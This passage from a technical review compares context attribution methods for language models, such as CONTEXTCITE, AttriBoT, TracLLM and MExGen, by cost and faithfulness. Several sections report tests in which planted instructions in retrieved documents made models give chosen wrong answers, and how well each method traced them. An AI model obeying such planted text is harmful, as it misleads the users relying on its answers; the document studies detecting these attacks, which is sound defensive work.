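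In one CONTEXTCITE example, Llama-3-8B described the January weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. With only 32 ablations, the method gave a score of 58.1 to a sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and 33.9 to one about McMurdo Station. The next-highest score was 3.06. Removing both top sentences lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so a linear model fitted well.

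With the penalty, 32 ablations are enough for 98 sentences, as long as only a few of the sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result showing that the number of ablations needs to grow only in proportion to k log n, where n is the number of passages and k is the number that affect the response. If k stays the same, going from 100 passages to 10,000 doubles the number of ablations, whereas leave-one-out would need 100 times as many passes as before. As in the variance formula, the number of influential passages matters much more than the length of the text.

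To check that k is small, they removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. For 95% of the statements, the count was at most 11 for news summarization and at most 6 for question answering. But this count is a form of leave-one-out, so it misses facts that the text states twice.

Masking many passages at once can take far less computation than leave-one-out. For 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each, 32 ablations that each keep half the text process about 1.6 million tokens, while leave-one-out processes about 100 million. The same ablations can be used to explain every sentence of the response. Still, Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, and they acknowledge that this may be too much for some uses. *Tokengeist* (2026), which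 traces influences through agents' conversations, uses 64 forward passes for each CONTEXTCITE call and one for attention-based methods.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested CONTEXTCITE on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each. Even with 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning on both the fall in log-probability and the LDS. More ablations improved its results further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, CONTEXTCITE again did best.

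It also found planted instructions. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the malicious sentence had the highest score. In two sets of about 20 attacks each on Phi-3-mini, it had the highest score 90% and 85% of the time. Most of the failures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe involved attacks that only partly worked, such as an instruction that added one false detail to an otherwise normal answer.

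None of these inputs was long by current standards. The tests excluded examples that did not fit in Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token window, and the average number of sentences ranged from 32 for the news articles to 166 for the Wikipedia articles. The claim that the method needs few ablations for much longer inputs therefore rests mainly on the statistical result, which assumes nearly linear effects.

### When a linear fit breaks

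Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems when many passages contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. If five passages state the same fact and each ablation deletes each passage with probability one half, only one ablation in 32 removes all five on average. A set of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never removing all five. In that case, the copies appear to have no effect, and the surrogate model gives them weights near zero.

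More ablations would solve only part of this problem. In the *Andor* example, the logit is −2.2 with neither passage and 2.2 with one or both. The best linear fit gives each passage a weight of 2.2 and predicts −1.1 with neither passage, 1.1 with one and 3.3 with both. It is off by 1.1 in every case, and more data won't improve it. In the Alice and Charlie example, each passage also gets a weight of 2.2, so these scores, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the two situations.

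A linear model also seems to work less well for single words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words, CONTEXTCITE still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. Deleting half the sentences can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text which says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John.

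A user can test the fit by holding out a few ablations and checking how well the surrogate model predicts them. This would expose the error in the *Andor* example, but it may miss errors caused by heavy repetition. If none of the fitted ablations removes all five copies, ten more probably won't either, and the surrogate model will appear to predict well.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) later compared four methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. CONTEXTCITE had the highest LDS on every dataset and model, but it usually trailed TracLLM when they scored the methods by whether the selected passages led to correct answers. They point out that the LDS favors CONTEXTCITE by design, because both use a sum of scores to predict the effects of random ablations.

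The surrogate model is also not guaranteed to be accurate for a given language model. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove an accuracy guarantee for a different method, which estimates every leave-one-out effect at once. The method reduces the attention to each passage by random amounts and uses derivatives of the output to estimate the effect of removing any one passage completely. The number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the input, but each evaluation takes longer on a longer input and requires more computation than a forward pass.

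The proof requires the model's output to be "stable", which limits how strongly it can respond to changes in the input. When the passages' effects add up, this means a fixed limit on the sum of their squares, the same sum that determines the noise in the Masked Sampling Procedure. The assumption would fail if ever more passages had strong effects. So far, Liaw and colleagues have tested the method only on a model with 1 billion parameters and a single prompt of 12 short paragraphs. They note that removing each paragraph in turn may be faster for this prompt.

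## Estimating the effect of each deletion at lower cost

Leave-one-out repeats nearly the same computation for every passage. Several methods compute the same scores, or estimate them, with less repetition.

### Context length probing

One early method removes text only from the front. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, show the model the last few tokens before a prediction, then gradually add earlier text and record how the prediction changes.

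They compare the probabilities of every possible next token, since many continuations may be plausible. Let p_c(t) be the probability of token t when the model sees only the last c tokens, and p(t) its probability with the longest context. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_c=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{p_c(t)}$$

measures how much information the shorter context loses. An earlier token's score is the fall in D_c when the context grows by that one token. One example comes from a scene in which a barn owl flies through a dining room window and a guest turns out to be terrified of birds. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, "owl" and "swoop" were among the tokens that most improved the prediction of "birds".

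In a single run on a stretch of text, the model predicts the second token from one token of context, the third from two, and so on. Repeating the run with the start moved forward one token each time therefore gives predictions of every token at every context length, with one run per token of the document. Moving the start ten tokens at a time cuts the computation to a tenth, but the scores then apply to blocks of ten tokens. Cífka and Liutkus moved it one token at a time on eight documents totaling 20,672 tokens. With three models and contexts of up to 1,023 tokens, this took 318 days of processor-core time, including debugging and discarded runs.

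That much computation is reasonable for explaining every prediction in a document, but the lawyer wants to explain only one answer. With 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each, adding one passage at a time from the end of the contract requires processing about 50 million tokens, half as many as leave-one-out.

Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means only that a token adds something the later text lacked, not that the token is important by itself. Unlike the Shapley value, this method adds the text in only one order, from last to first. In the *Andor* example, the later passage gets the whole 0.8 and the earlier one gets zero. In the Alice and Charlie example, the earlier passage gets all the credit. If the price-review clause and the schedule would each be enough for the answer "60 days", the credit goes to whichever is nearer the end of the contract.

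### Three shortcuts in AttriBoT

*AttriBoT* estimates a large model's leave-one-out scores with three devices that users can combine.

The first method is caching, which is exact apart from rounding. A token's internal representations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing passage 600 of 1,000 doesn't change the representations of the first 599. The model can reuse its stored attention keys and values for those passages (the vectors that later tokens read from earlier ones) and compute only the last 400. Averaged over all the deletions, this halves the number of tokens to process. Liu and colleagues measured a 1.6-fold speed-up, compared with the theoretical 2-fold. Context length probing can't use caching, because removing the first token changes the representations of all the later ones.

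Caching saves less of the attention work than of the other work, because the tokens it skips come early and have less text before them to attend to. A full pass over T tokens computes about T²/2 attention pairs, and a pass that starts from a random point computes T²/3 on average, so caching saves a third of the pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B at 100,000 tokens, where attention is more than half the computation, this lowers the theoretical speed-up from 2 to about 1.7.

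The second method scores large units before small ones. It scores each paragraph by removing it, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from this shortened text. Suppose the 1,000 passages form 100 groups of ten, and the method keeps the three highest-scoring groups. The first round takes 100 passes over 99,000 tokens each, and the second takes 30 passes over 2,900 tokens each. The total is about 10 million tokens, a tenth of the 100 million for plain leave-one-out.

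This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, with Llama-3.1-70B, the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Most HotpotQA paragraphs are irrelevant to the question, though, so a few large scores probably account for much of this correlation. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both score near zero in the first round and may be left out of the second. Liu and colleagues advise removing duplicates first, but restatements in a contract often use different words.

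The third method replaces the large model with a smaller proxy. The proxy takes the text, the question and the large model's answer as input, and computes leave-one-out scores for that answer. It doesn't need to be able to produce the answer itself. For more accuracy, the large model can then rescore the passages the proxy ranks highest.

| Device | Theoretical speed-up | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA |
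|---|---|---|
| Caching | 2 | Exact apart from rounding |
| Paragraphs first, then sentences | Up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and sums of sentence scores |
| Proxy with 8 billion parameters | About 9 | Correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores |
| Proxy with 1 billion parameters | 70 | Correlation of 0.88 with the large model's scores |
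| 8-billion proxy, then the large model on the top ten sentences | About 9 on long inputs | The top ten include 85% of the most influential sentences |

Together, the techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. At that speed, the scores' agreement with human labels of the important sentences fell by only 10% compared with exact leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues measured agreement by mean average precision, which is highest when a method ranks all the important sentences first. However, agreement with human labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. They also report that the estimates stay closer to the human labels than to the large model's own scores, so faithfulness fell by more than 10%.

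These methods speed up the computation by a constant factor but don't change how it grows with input length. Ignoring the computation for attention, exact leave-one-out on 100,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take an A100 about 12 hours at peak speed. Caching, groups of ten passages and an 8-billion-parameter proxy would reduce this to about four minutes. A million tokens would still take 100 times as long, about seven hours, unless the groups were also made larger.

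The accuracy figures come from much shorter texts. The three datasets averaged between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens per example, with 38 to 50 passages. Liu and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and excluded research papers with 60 paragraphs or more, so that computing exact leave-one-out scores as a reference would remain feasible. It is therefore unknown whether a proxy's scores would still correlate at 0.94 over 1,000 passages.

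Choosing ablations more carefully saves less computation. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) pick each new ablation based on the results so far, as a gambler might try several slot machines and return to the ones that pay out. Their method needed up to 30% fewer queries to the model than existing methods, and its attributions were at least as good.

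### When a proxy is a good substitute

Of AttriBoT's three techniques, only the proxy also works for models whose probabilities outsiders can't see, such as GPT-6 Astra, because it needs only the large model's answer. But other comparisons between models are less favorable to using a proxy than AttriBoT's correlations are.

*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares small and large models on classification tasks, using the attribution methods LIME and SHAP. Agreement between their attributions was generally low in all three model families, which included BERT and Llama-2. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Every pair of models agreed less on the effects of removing sentences than on the predictions. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, the agreement score fell from 0.451 to 0.168.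 The models mostly agreed on how strongly a deletion changed their internal state (an r² of 0.86), but agreed much less on whether the change favored "yes" or "no" (an r² of 0.20).

The kind of question may explain part of the difference. Answers in HotpotQA are often names or dates that appear in one or two sentences, so removing those sentences should affect almost any competent model. For a yes-or-no question, a sentence can count for or against the answer, and two models may weigh it differently. The choice of proxy also matters. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped somewhat when they used Mistral 7B, which is from another developer, as a proxy for Llama-3.1-70B.

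A proxy that behaves more like the large model isn't always better at finding evidence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested five model configurations for explaining the actions of AI agents. Two Granite models reproduced the recorded actions much less often than the acting model, Qwen3.5-9B, did when rerun, yet they ranked the annotated sources higher than it did with the paper's own attribution method. The rankings were scored against external annotations, so they show that a proxy can find relevant text but not that the acting model used it.

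This distinction matters most when the large model makes a mistake that the proxy would not. If the large model took "60 days" from the price-review clause, the proxy's scores may still identify the schedule as the source. The large model may also have learned more in training than its proxy, in which case the proxy's scores will tend to overstate how much the answer depended on the contract.

### Sketching the effect of every deletion

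Liaw and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, estimate the leave-one-out scores from derivatives of the model itself, without a proxy.

The method assigns each passage a number, w_i, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). In every attention head, it multiplies the passage's share of the attention by 1 − w_i, then rescales all the shares so that they again add up to one. When w_i = 1, no later token can attend to the passage, which is equivalent to deleting it while keeping the other tokens at their original positions.

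Write φ(w) for the log-probability of the answer at dial settings w. Near the full input, where all the dials are at 0, φ has a Taylor series:

$$\varphi(w)=\varphi(0)+\sum_i d_i w_i+\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}w_iw_j+\sum_{i,j,k}B_{ijk}w_iw_jw_k+\dots$$

Turning only dial i all the way to 1 leaves a single coefficient of each order, so removing passage i changes the log-probability by

$$d_i+A_{ii}+B_{iii}+\dots$$

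One backward pass gives all the first-order terms d_i exactly. The higher-order terms are harder to compute because 1,000 passages have a million second-order coefficients and a billion third-order ones, although the leave-one-out scores depend on only 1,000 of each.

Random directions make it possible to estimate these without computing the rest. Draw a random number x_i for each passage and measure how the gradient changes as all the dials move in proportion to these numbers. At second order, this gives the vector Ax (after halving) for about the cost of a few gradients. Then multiply its entry for passage i by x_i:

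$$x_i(Ax)_i=A_{ii}x_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}A_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

If the random numbers are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean square of one, the last sum averages to zero, leaving A_ii.

For example, suppose two passages have A₁₁ = −1, A₂₂ = −2 and A₁₂ = A₂₁ = 0.5, and each x_i is 1 or −1. The estimates are −0.5 and −1.5 for x = (1, 1), and −1.5 and −2.5 for x = (1, −1). They average to −1 and −2, the correct values of A₁₁ and A₂₂. Each direction x gives an estimate for every passage at once, whether there are two or 10,000. From the third order on, real random numbers no longer give the right averages, so Liaw and colleagues use complex ones.

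The noise comes largely from the coefficients A_ij, which describe how passage i interacts with other passages. In the Masked Sampling Procedure, by contrast, the other passages add noise even when they don't interact with passage i. To limit the noise, Liaw and colleagues discard the most extreme estimates before averaging the rest. They also use the same random directions to find the passages with the noisiest estimates, then remove those passages one by one to get their exact scores.

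### The bound and the stability assumption

If φ is stable, this procedure estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with a probability of 99%, using on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

calls to the model. A call is either an ordinary pass with one passage removed or a more expensive computation along one random direction. The number of passages doesn't appear in the formula.

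Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any method that uses only φ's values, its gradients and the gradients' derivatives along chosen directions needs at least this order of calls in the worst case, unless there are few enough passages to remove each one individually. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which the task amounts to estimating the diagonal of an unknown matrix from its products with chosen vectors. The bound doesn't rule out faster methods that use the model's internal structure.

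The stability assumption comes from Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, which uses it to predict how a model would behave if its developers had left out some of the training data. To define it, square all the coefficients of order r, add them up and take the square root. Call the result ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖. The function is α-stable if

$$\|T^{(r)}\|\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1. The guarantee uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients shrinks fourfold with each order. This lets the procedure stop after a few orders, and it also limits the noise. The error in the guarantee is ε times α(4), so the bound is independent of the input's length only if α(4) doesn't grow with that length.

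A single attention head shows how a passage can violate the assumption. If the passage has a share p of the head's attention, turning its dial to w changes the share to p(1 − w)/(1 − pw). Apart from its sign, the coefficient at order r is (1 − p)pʳ. For p = 0.9, the first-order term predicts that removing the passage lowers its share by 0.09, but the share actually falls by 0.9. The series needs 21 orders to get within 0.1 of the true value. Its terms shrink at least fourfold with each order only if p is at most a quarter. A real answer depends on many heads and layers, so the series may approximate it better or worse than this, but it is likely to be least accurate for the passages that a user most wants to find.

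There is little evidence that real models are stable. Gunn tested microgpt, a tiny model, after 1,000 training steps on a list of names. The coefficients shrank quickly over 100 orders, but Gunn did not examine how they change with model size or the amount of data.

Liaw and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short paragraphs on unrelated subjects. The question was what color a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh paragraph contained the answer. That paragraph also had the largest gradient, so they removed it to get its exact score, then put it back and estimated the effects of the other 11. They ran 128 trials with eight random directions each and computed terms up to the fourth order. The estimated size of the coefficients fell with each order, as stability requires. The estimates also varied less than those from an adaptation of Gunn's method with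 the same number of directions.

But the method estimated only the effects of irrelevant paragraphs, since the exact step had already handled the relevant one. The test therefore can't show whether random directions would reveal an important passage. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal".

### What the bound needs at 100,000 tokens

The bound helps on a long contract only if it requires fewer calls than plain leave-one-out. With the constants in Liaw and colleagues' proof, an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure would take about 114,000 calls, while leave-one-out needs only 1,000 passes for 1,000 passages. Constants in proofs are often far larger than necessary, so the method might work with many fewer calls, as it did in the small test.

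Each call along a random direction also takes a lot of computation, roughly as much as 24 forward passes. A gradient takes about as much as three passes, complex numbers roughly double that, and carrying four orders multiplies it by about four. By this rough estimate, the method can use about 40 directions before it takes more computation than the 1,000 passes of leave-one-out. If scoring groups of ten passages first reduces leave-one-out to about 100 full-length passes, the limit falls to four directions. For single tokens, leave-one-out would need 100,000 passes, so the limit rises to more than 4,000 directions.

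Memory is another obstacle. The vectors that Llama-3.1-8B produces at 100,000 tokens take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but the test with 12 paragraphs used complex numbers of 16 bytes each. At that precision, storing four orders would take about 840 gigabytes. Using lower precision, or recomputing some of the vectors when needed, would reduce this.

Stability would also have to hold as the input gets longer. If every pair of 1,000 passages had a coefficient of 0.001, the second-order total ‖T⁽²⁾‖ would be 1. For 100,000 separate tokens with the same coefficients, it would be 100, and keeping the same absolute error would take more than 100 times as many calls. For stability to hold, the interactions must therefore become rarer or weaker as the input grows. This seems plausible for a question that depends on one clause, but less so for a summary that draws on the whole contract.

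Even a perfect estimate would handle repeated facts as poorly as leave-one-out does. Gunn's original scheme can predict the effect of deleting several items together if the coefficients meet a stricter limit. For five items, that limit must shrink about ninefold with each order instead of fourfold. Someone would still have to know which five passages to delete.

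## Searching from large passages to small ones

As a shortcut, AttriBoT scores paragraphs before sentences, which is a simple coarse-to-fine search. Searches with more levels score a few large pieces of the input, discard the low-scoring ones, split the rest and repeat until the pieces are small enough to be useful.

Suppose that one passage out of 1,000 led to an answer. A search could split the text in two, score each half on its own and keep the half with the higher score. It would reach the passage after ten rounds, or 20 forward passes. With passages of 100 tokens, the search would process about 200,000 tokens, because each round processes half as many as the one before. Leave-one-out would process about 100 million. But the search works only if a large piece scores high whenever it contains something that matters.

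### How TracLLM searches

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for outputs that depend on several passages. The user chooses K, the number of passages to report. With 200 passages and K = 5, the search runs as follows:

1. Keep halving the document until there are more than five groups. This gives two groups, then four, then eight groups of 25 passages each.
2. Score the eight groups, for example by treating each group as a single passage and estimating its Shapley value. Keep the five highest-scoring groups and discard the other three, which contain 75 passages.
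3. Split each remaining group in half. Score the ten new groups of 12 or 13 passages and again keep five.
4. Repeat with groups of six or seven passages, then three or four, then one or two, until five single passages remain.

This takes at most six rounds. Each round removes the discarded passages from the input, so the next round scores the remaining groups in a much shorter text.

Estimating Shapley values from e random orders takes about one forward pass per group per order. No round has more than 2K groups, and doubling the number of passages n adds one round. The number of forward passes therefore grows in proportion to K·e·log n, compared with about e·n for estimating Shapley values for all the passages directly.

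| With 20 orders, K = 5 and 100 tokens per passage | 200 passages | 1,000 passages | 10,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, at most | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Passes, group search | 1,160 | 1,560 | 2,360 |
| Passes, plain Shapley estimate | 4,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens read, group search | 4.5 million | 23 million | 230 million |
| Tokens read, plain Shapley estimate | 40 million | 1 billion | 100 billion |

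The number of tokens grows faster than the number of passes, because the model still reads most of the document in the first rounds. The token count is proportional to n for the search and to n² for the plain estimate. By this count, the plain estimate should take about 17.7 times as much work as the search for 400 passages, close to the 18-fold difference that Wang and colleagues measured on an input of 40,000 words.

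### Averaging only the largest effects

When TracLLM uses Shapley scoring, it averages only the largest 20% of the rises in probability that a group causes across the sampled orders, or the top four of 20. In the Alice and Charlie example, this raises each passage's score from 0.4 to 0.8, because it leaves out the orders in which the passage adds nothing. Repetition makes the difference larger. If any one of five passages is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.16, but its top four rises out of 20 average about 0.66.

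These scores no longer add up to the total rise in probability. In the *Andor* example, both passages get 0.8, which is also the total rise. The change also gives irrelevant groups positive scores. If such a group's effects vary randomly around zero, the top four of 20 average about 1.3 standard deviations above zero. This matters little if the relevant groups have much larger effects. Wang and colleagues chose 20% rather than 5% for more stable results. The averaging usually improved precision and recall slightly, and in one test it raised both from 0.78 to 0.90.

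The full version of TracLLM runs the search three times, once each with keep-one, leave-one-out and the modified Shapley score. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

### The guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley scoring finds every relevant passage in two idealized cases, provided K is at least the number of relevant passages. In the first case, the model gives the output only when all the passages in a certain set are present, as in the Alice and Charlie example. In the second, any one passage in the set is enough, as in the *Andor* example. In both cases, the value function is 1 if the model gives the output and 0 otherwise.

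A group with no relevant passage never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with a relevant passage has a positive value because it changes the output in at least one order. It does so when it comes first if any one relevant passage is enough, or when it comes last if all are needed. At most K groups contain a relevant passage, so the search keeps all of them in every round.

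The search estimates the Shapley values from a sample of orders. Suppose five groups each contain one copy of a sufficient passage. With 20 orders, there is about a 6% chance in each round that at least one group is never the first of the five and so gets no credit.

Both idealized cases also assume that no passage counts against the output. In the lawyer's contract, the schedule supports the answer "60 days", but clause 14.2 on its own supports "90 days". If the two are in the same group, their effects may partly cancel, and the search may discard that group even though it contains the source of the answer.

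### The test with planted instructions

Wang and colleagues also ran TracLLM in their test with five planted copies of an instruction telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. One part of the test used 100 documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The documents averaged about 11,000 words.

In a variant with three copies of the planted instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer for 77% of the documents. It never did so without the instruction, and removing the five passages that TracLLM selected reduced the share to 3%, so the planted text was the cause.

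| Method | Precision with five copies | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |
| Keep-one | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| CONTEXTCITE, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| Shapley estimate, 5 orders | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| Shapley estimate, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| Self-citation (asking the model) | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 |

Wang and colleagues limited CONTEXTCITE and the five-order Shapley estimate to roughly the same computing time as TracLLM. With 20 orders, the Shapley estimate was as precise as TracLLM but took more than four times as long.

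Keep-one was as precise as TracLLM and almost 100 times faster, because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer on its own. Leave-one-out fails for the same reason. The test therefore mainly measures how well a method handles several interchangeable causes. It provides little evidence of how well a method would handle a contract that states the notice period once, or an answer that depends on two clauses together.

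The planted instruction also contained the question and the wrong answer word for word. Wang and colleagues ranked the passages by how similar they were in meaning to the answer, without running the language model. This ranking reached a precision of 0.72, the same as CONTEXTCITE. A plain text search for the wrong answer might have done better. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace what the model computed.

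TracLLM has more of an advantage in other variants. With only one copy of the instruction, its average recall over three datasets was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for keep-one. Part of this gap may come from instructions split across two passages, since neither half is enough alone.

In another test, one planted text gave Bob's favorite phrase and a second told the model to answer with that phrase. GPT-4o-mini needed both to give the wrong answer. TracLLM had a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.14 for keep-one. This is the strongest evidence that the search can find causes that keep-one misses. But the published comparison for this test includes only these two methods. Leave-one-out might also have done well, because removing either text should change the answer.

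Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM on cases without planted text. Among 303 Reddit comments, it identified the joke behind Google's advice to put glue on pizza. However, the test used Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy for Google's model, so it shows that a proxy can find the comment. In ordinary question answering over 50 retrieved passages, a separate model judged that TracLLM's top passage corroborated the answer in 77% of cases.

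### MExGen

Wang and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o-mini's probabilities, so they had it answer again from each reduced input and compared the new answer's wording with the original's. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to compare answers for its method, MExGen.

One way to compare the two answers is to turn each into a vector that represents its meaning and measure how close the vectors are. Another, BERTScore, does this token by token. A third uses a separate model to estimate how probable the original answer is given the new one. All three require the model being explained to write a new answer for every ablation. They may also miss small changes that matter, since "60 days" and "90 days" are very similar as text.

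Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the resulting scores with scores based on the model's probabilities. The rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.58 for news summaries and between 0.44 and 0.47 for questions about short texts, so a user without access to probabilities would get a noticeably different ranking. The researchers recommend using probabilities where available, because the probability-based scores did well on every evaluation measure they used.

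MExGen first scores large units such as sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. When explaining a summary, it splits at most three sentences, according to a 2024 version of the paper. It keeps the other sentences in the input as whole units and scores them again alongside the phrases. A sentence that scored low in the first round can therefore score high in the second, but it won't be split.

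This saves a lot of computation. One version of MExGen, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate model to ten ablations per unit. An article of 40 sentences and 1,000 words would need 10,000 ablations if every word were a unit. Scoring the 40 sentences first takes 400 ablations. If three sentences are then split into four phrases each, the second round has 49 units and takes another 490, for a total of 890.

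To stay close to the original input, C-LIME removes at most three units at a time. It therefore can't detect the effect of a fact that appears in four sentences, because at least one copy always remains. Another version, L-SHAP, estimates a unit's effect by removing it together with up to two others within two positions of it. If the contract states the notice period on pages 10 and 290, L-SHAP never removes both statements together, and each may score zero.

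Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news articles and single paragraphs, which are far shorter than the lawyer's contract. They removed the highest-scored parts, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP, a method that gives the same score to all tokens in a cluster. MExGen with plain leave-one-out came close to C-LIME, which suggests these texts contained little repetition.

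Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of news summaries to 88 people who worked with language models at a large technology company. When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% chose the one based on probabilities. The researchers conclude that explanations may sometimes be no worse without access to probabilities. But the participants' choices measure how plausible the explanations seemed, and the deletion tests favored probabilities. In the 2024 version, 56% preferred explanations that included phrases to those with only sentences, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

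### Focus-LIME

Focus-LIME, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, searches with a proxy model and computes the final scores with the target model, the one that gave the answer. It runs LIME on the paragraphs using the proxy, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into sentences and repeats until only a small region remains. It then runs LIME on the words in that region using the target model. Each ablation deletes about half of these words and leaves the rest of the document in place.

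This is meant to prevent attribution dilution. If the proxy narrows a 6,000-word contract to a 100-word region, 1,000 ablations average ten per word instead of 0.17.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this on the same contracts and scientific papers as plain LIME, using yes-or-no questions. Their AOPC is the drop in the probability of the original answer, averaged over removals of the top 1 to 100 words.

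| Fall in probability | Top 10 words removed | Top 50 removed | Top 100 removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, GPT-4o | 0.221 | 0.452 | 0.753 | 0.481 |
| Contracts, DeepSeek V3 | 0.164 | 0.546 | 0.775 | 0.524 |
| Papers, GPT-4o | 0.102 | 0.356 | 0.408 | 0.287 |
| Papers, DeepSeek V3 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.375 | 0.287 |
| Plain LIME, all four cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros reported for plain LIME may be rounded. Even removing random words should occasionally remove some of the evidence and change the average a little, and the paper's text describes these scores as "negligible".

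The measure may also be insensitive. A model often gives a yes-or-no answer with a probability very close to 1. If removing a few words lowers it from 0.9999 to 0.9996, the change is only 0.0003, which rounds to zero, even though the odds against the answer have quadrupled. So the zeros show that plain LIME didn't find words that could overturn the answer, but its scores may still have contained some information.

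Focus-LIME clearly found such words, but the test doesn't show how much of this success comes from the word scores and how much from the choice of region. If the region is not much larger than 100 words, removing 100 words from it will delete most of the evidence, however the words are ranked. Removing random words from the same region and comparing the results would separate the two effects. The results for the top ten words are a better test of the word scores, and there the probability fell by 0.07 to 0.22.

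Using a proxy seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. For GPT-4o on contracts, the AOPC was 0.481 with the proxy and 0.489 for a variant without one. The paper implies in one passage that the target model narrows the region itself in this variant, but states in another that the variant skips the narrowing. The first description is more likely to be right, because skipping the narrowing would make the variant almost the same as plain LIME, which scored zero.

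Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared the highest-scored words with the evidence that lawyers had marked in the contracts. With GPT-4o as the target, Focus-LIME's recall was 0.43, 0.65 and 0.91 for selections of three increasing sizes. The largest selection contained twice as many words as the lawyers had marked, so more than half of its words were outside the marked evidence. The paper gives the smallest size as 50% of the marked length in one place and 100% in another. A recall of 0.43 is close to the maximum of 0.5 if the size was 50%, but less than half of the maximum of 1 if it was 100%.

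In a further test on film reviews averaging 228 words, narrowing the region raised the AOPC by 11.4% on average. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried many regions for each review and chose the best one afterwards.

### When the search discards evidence

A search can't recover evidence that it discarded in an earlier round. With K = 5, TracLLM discards three of its eight groups in the first round, whatever their scores. If a summary draws evenly on 40 passages throughout a document, the search loses 15 of them in that round. Even when few passages matter, the risk of error grows with each round. If an important passage has a 98% chance of surviving each round, it has an 89% chance of surviving six rounds and a 78% chance of surviving twelve.

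Losing a passage also changes the scores of the remaining ones, and the change depends on whether the method deletes discarded text. TracLLM deletes it, so if the search discards "Bob is taller than Charlie", then "Alice is taller than Bob" no longer has any effect and may be discarded too. In the *Andor* example, losing one passage gives the other full credit. Focus-LIME leaves discarded text in place, so the passage about Alice and Bob keeps its effect, but the remaining *Andor* passage scores zero because the model can still read the date in the discarded one.

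Focus-LIME may also discard the evidence that caused the target model's error. Suppose the target took "60 days" from the clause on price reviews, but the proxy selects only the schedule as relevant. Focus-LIME then uses the target to score the words of the schedule, leaving the price-review clause in place. Deleting words from the schedule does not change the target's answer, so all the scores are close to zero. From these scores, the lawyer could at least tell that the search had missed the source.

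Wang and colleagues suggest a way to recover some of the lost evidence. After each search, the user removes the selected passages from the full document and checks whether the model still gives the same output. If it does, the search starts again on all the remaining text, including passages it discarded earlier. With ten copies of a planted instruction, this method averaged 2.11 searches, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80.

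Repeating the search helps only when the evidence is redundant. If the model needs two passages and the search has found only one, removing that one changes the output, so the procedure stops without finding the other. Running the model on the selected passages alone would show that a passage is missing, but not where it is in the document.

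## Passages that matter only together

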